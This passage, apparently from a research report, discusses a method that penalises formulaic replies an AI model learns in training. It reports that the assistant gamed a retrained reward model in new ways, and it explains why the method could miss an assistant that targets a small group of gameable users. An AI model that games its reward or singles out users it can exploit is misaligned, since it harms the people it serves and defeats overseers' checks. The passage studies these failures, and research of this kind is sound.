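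They also tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the original 30,000 or so training examples. Each pair had a good reply and one that showed a habit from the penalty list. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on a test set, and the assistant learned to game it too, mostly in new ways. This is a reason to keep watching an assistant throughout training instead of relying on a single correction.

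These experiments concern repetitive and formulaic replies. Nobody measured whether the simulated patients came to believe something false or to depend on the assistant. The method could in principle also penalise flattering the user or hiding risks, if the language model that writes the penalties detected this in the transcripts. It can penalise only behaviour that has already appeared, and checking every reply adds computation to training.

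The program would also have trouble with an assistant that targets a small group. The 32 replies come from 16 different prompts, and the program keeps a new penalty only if the habit appears for at least two of them. If 2% of prompts came from gameable users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, only about 4% of samples would include at least two such users. Even if the program added a suitable penalty, it might not last, because each training step uses 32 prompts and about half of these batches would contain no gameable user to trigger it.
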